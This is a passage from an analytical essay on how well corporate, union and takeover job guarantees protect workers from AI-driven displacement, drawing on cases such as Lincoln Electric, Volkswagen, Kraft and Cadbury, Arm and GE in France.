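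None of the three parts commits a company to keeping anyone. The text, in the World Economic Forum's *Creating Opportunities For All In The Intelligent Age*, offers skills to workers who need new roles "as current roles are displaced by AI". Most of the 120 million people do not work for the companies that signed. HP's five million, for example, will mostly be people who take its free courses or receive help through its partners.

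The pledge may not even add much training. Cisco promised to train 25 million people by 2030, but by the end of its 2025 financial year, before the companies signed, it had already counted 11.9 million towards that goal. The pledge therefore includes training that was already happening, much as a subsidy can go to a job that was never at risk.

A firm can also train its workers and still dismiss some of them. Accenture, the consulting firm, promised to train 10 million people and says it has taught the basics of generative AI to more than 550,000 of its own staff. In September 2025 its chief executive, Julie Sweet, told investors that the company was dismissing people it could not realistically retrain in the skills it needed.

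### Companies known for never laying people off

Some firms have avoided layoffs for decades, out of policy or habit. Two of the best known stopped in 2025.

Southwest Airlines had gone 53 years without a mass layoff, even when flights were grounded after September 2001 and during the pandemic. In February 2025 it announced it would cut 1,750 jobs, 15% of its corporate staff. The airline was still profitable, but its costs had risen. Elliott, the fund that had put pressure on AT&T, had bought a large stake in 2024 and won several board seats for its candidates. Southwest's founders had treated job security as part of the culture, but that tradition did not oblige a new board to protect jobs.

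Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest software services company, had long offered unusually secure jobs, but in July 2025 it announced that it would cut about 2% of its workforce, or some 12,000 people, mostly in middle and senior posts. K. Krithivasan, its chief executive, denied that AI was the cause and attributed the cuts to mismatched skills and difficulty placing people on projects. Headcount then fell by almost 20,000 in the three months to September, though TCS was very profitable throughout.

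Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment in Ohio, put its job guarantee in writing in 1958. It guarantees US employees with at least three years' service 30 hours of work a week. In return, they must accept transfers at the new job's pay and work overtime when orders are high. The company can end the guarantee with six months' notice.

When its sales collapsed in the recession of the early 1980s, Lincoln cut hours and asked for volunteers to sell welders. About 50 factory workers volunteered and brought in some $10 million in sales. Lincoln also kept the guarantee through the 2008–2009 recession. The arrangement works like short-time work without the subsidy. Workers bear the loss of up to a quarter of their hours, so it suits a temporary shock. Workers' duty to accept transfers is more relevant to AI, because it lets the firm move people whose old work has gone.

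Lincoln's guarantee did not cover the company's foreign factories, several of which closed in the early 1990s after heavy losses, and new employees have no protection for their first three years.

Torani, a Californian maker of flavoured syrups with about 500 employees, has never laid anyone off in its 101 years, according to *No layoffs in 101 years* (Chowdhury, 2026). Its chief executive, Melanie Dulbecco, says employees are more willing to try AI because they trust the company to keep them. If so, a firm would itself benefit from promising not to cut jobs, because staff who fear for their jobs may hide how much of their work software could do.

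Torani's growth has made the record much easier to maintain, because a fast-growing firm can automate a great deal of work and still need all its employees. When Dulbecco joined in 1991, the company had nine employees and revenue of $700,000, or about $78,000 each. It now expects more than $800 million, or about $1.6 million each. Revenue per employee has risen about twentyfold, not adjusted for inflation, but sales grew by more than 20% a year, so the staff still grew by around 12% a year.

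IKEA's largest retailer, Ingka Group, found other work for people whose tasks a chatbot took over. By 2023 the chatbot had handled about 47% of customer enquiries to Ingka's call centres. Ingka had meanwhile trained 8,500 call-centre staff as interior design advisers. Its remote design advice business, which includes their work, brought in €1.3 billion in the 2022 financial year. Ingka could redeploy these workers successfully because customers wanted to buy the new service.

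However, Ingka had not promised to keep these workers, and it does not generally avoid job cuts. In 2018 it announced plans to eliminate 7,500 office jobs and create 11,500 others, many in new stores.

### Guarantees in a union contract

When a promise is part of a collective agreement, employees have someone who can object if the employer breaks it. Volkswagen's promise is among the longest-running. In late 1993 the German carmaker had about 30,000 more workers than it needed. It agreed with the union IG Metall to cut the working week to four days, reduce annual pay and rule out compulsory redundancies. The two sides renewed the guarantee repeatedly, and the last version was due to run until the end of 2029.

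In September 2024 Volkswagen gave notice that it would end its job guarantee early, which would have allowed dismissals from July 2025. About 100,000 workers went on strike for several hours at a time. In December Volkswagen and the union agreed on a new guarantee until the end of 2030. In exchange, workers gave up pay rises and bonuses, and the union accepted that Volkswagen would cut more than 35,000 German jobs by 2030 through early retirement, voluntary departures and attrition.

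Volkswagen also cut its annual intake of apprentices from 1,400 to 600 starting in 2026, which means 4,000 fewer apprentices by 2030. Existing staff kept their protection, and much of the adjustment fell on people who had not yet joined.

The new guarantee may not last either. The American Bazaar, a news site, reported in a September 2026 headline that layoffs at Volkswagen could reach 100,000 as US tariffs hit the company. That number may include voluntary departures and job cuts abroad, which a German ban on compulsory redundancies would not prevent.

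Volkswagen's workers have more influence than most. Their representatives hold half the seats on the board that supervises management, and the state of Lower Saxony, where several of the company's plants are, has a fifth of the votes at shareholder meetings. Even so, the guarantee in practice committed the company only to negotiate before dismissing people. This still helped workers a great deal, because it secured five more years of the guarantee and a slower reduction in staff. General Motors' Jobs Bank ended similarly, when the company could no longer afford it.

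Several American unions have negotiated rules about technology. In 2023 the Culinary Workers Union, which represents hotel and casino staff in Las Vegas, won up to six months' notice of new technology that affects jobs. It also won severance of $2,000 per year of service for workers who lose their jobs because of that technology. A hotel that replaced a ten-year employee costing $4,000 a month with software costing $1,000 a month would recover the $20,000 severance in about seven months, so the contract compensates workers more than it protects their jobs. Dockers on the US East Coast went further in early 2025. Their contract prohibits fully automated equipment until 2030 and requires employers to add workers when they install semi-automated cranes.

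An agreement can also be useful without promising to keep jobs, as a case at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia shows. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs, saying that a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and having team leaders answer the phones.

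On 21 August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It admitted that it had not considered all the relevant facts and that the jobs were not redundant. The staff could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave with a payoff.

Australian law gave the union grounds to challenge the cuts, because a redundancy there is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, has consulted staff as its agreement requires, and could not reasonably redeploy them. The union's members could also see how many calls were coming in, which no regulator would have known so quickly. But the software had not taken over the work, so these employees were not displaced in the sense used here. The bank's reversal corrected a mistake, and the same rules would have protected the staff much less if the bot had worked.

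### Promises made to win a takeover

Companies often make promises about jobs when they want politicians or shareholders to accept a takeover. When the American food company Kraft bid for the British chocolate maker Cadbury in September 2009, it said it believed it could keep open the Somerdale factory near Bristol, which Cadbury had planned to close. Kraft gained control in February 2010. A week later it announced that it would close the factory after all, with the loss of about 400 jobs.

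The Takeover Panel, which regulates British takeovers, publicly criticised Kraft in May 2010 for making a statement without a reasonable basis. It imposed no fine and did not try to reopen the factory. Kraft had meanwhile made a firmer promise to Parliament that it would make no further compulsory redundancies in UK manufacturing for two years. In December 2011, Kraft announced about 200 more job cuts, which it planned to make through voluntary redundancy and redeployment.

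Britain changed its rules in response. From 2011, bidders had to state their plans for employees and normally stick to them for a year. Britain changed the rules again in 2015, after the drug company Pfizer, in its failed bid for AstraZeneca, offered the government research commitments that it could adjust if circumstances changed significantly. Since then, bidders have had to choose between a statement of intention, which only has to be honest and reasonable when they make it, and a post-offer undertaking, which binds them for a stated period. They must name in advance any conditions that would release them from an undertaking. The Panel can require progress reports, appoint an independent supervisor and ask a court to enforce the undertaking.

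SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, gave the first prominent undertakings of this kind when it bought the chip designer Arm in 2016. It promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double Arm's UK staff within five years. Arm met the staffing target by the deadline in September 2021. Six months later, after SoftBank's plan to sell Arm to Nvidia collapsed, Arm announced it would cut 12% to 15% of its staff worldwide, mostly in Britain and the United States.

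Arm's record is the best argument for enforceable promises. But Arm was growing and SoftBank wanted it to hire engineers, so nobody can say how many people it would have hired without the promise.

When General Electric (GE) agreed in 2014 to buy the power business of the French company Alstom, it promised the French government that it would create a net 1,000 jobs in France by the end of 2018 or pay €50,000 for each job it fell short. By the deadline it had created 25. In 2019 it agreed to pay €50 million into a fund for French industry, and that May it announced more than 1,000 job cuts in France, most of them in Belfort, where it made gas turbines.

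GE's penalty for each missing job was less than the cost of employing a typical French factory worker for a year. Demand for gas turbines had collapsed, so GE paid once and avoided wages it would have owed every year. Unlike Kraft's critics, the government did receive money.

### Why some promises hold

Time limits mattered a good deal in these cases. Several firms kept their promise and cut jobs soon after it ended.

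| Company | Promise ended | Kept? | Next large cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | June 2020 | Yes | August 2020 |
| Morgan Stanley | December 2020 | Yes | December 2022 |
| Arm | September 2021 | Yes | March 2022 |
| General Electric | December 2018 | No, paid the penalty | May 2019 |

If AI has taken over the work, a short promise, like a short subsidy, mostly postpones the loss.

The size of the penalty needed depends on what the firm would save by breaking its promise. The insurer's surplus clerk costs 1,000 a month more than she produces, so a penalty of 50,000, the amount in GE's agreement, would make it worth keeping her for up to 50 months. If software did all her work, keeping her would cost the insurer her full pay of 4,000 a month, and the same penalty would make it worth keeping her for only twelve and a half months. A fixed penalty therefore becomes a weaker deterrent as the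 technology improves. The agreement could instead tie the penalty to the time left on the guarantee, so that an insurer that dismisses her three years early owes three years' pay.

Promises are also easier to enforce if someone can check them. Anyone could see that the Somerdale factory had closed, and an auditor could count GE's jobs in France. "No significant layoffs" is much harder to judge, and nobody can verify a promise to put people first. For AI, the easiest promise to check would be a list of named employees who will still have a job on a given date, like the list of printers whose jobs New York newspapers guaranteed in 1974.

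Private or charitable owners can be more patient than a listed company's shareholders, but ownership alone doesn't protect jobs. Torani is privately owned and a foundation owns Ingka, but TCS cut staff even though charitable trusts own most of the holding company that controls it. Outside investors seem to have made promises harder to keep at AT&T and Southwest. The investor Elliott had not made those promises, and its returns did not depend on keeping them.

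Profits do not explain the pattern well either, since Salesforce, TCS and the Commonwealth Bank were all profitable when they announced cuts. Torani and Ingka, however, had other work that customers would pay for. A firm without such work would struggle to keep a promise that its rivals had not made.

These cases are a biased sample. Journalists write about companies that go a century without a layoff or break a promise within a week, but seldom about those that keep an ordinary promise. Companies that expect to grow are also the most willing to make such promises. Hardly any studies compare firms that made a pledge with similar firms that did not, apart from the research on the Business Roundtable's statement, which was not a promise about jobs.

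The closest evidence on binding agreements is the earlier comparison of more and less unionised areas in Germany, which at least covers whole labour markets rather than only well-known firms. A better test would follow firms with and without job guarantees after they adopt the same AI system, and count both how many employees stay and how many fewer people the firms hire.
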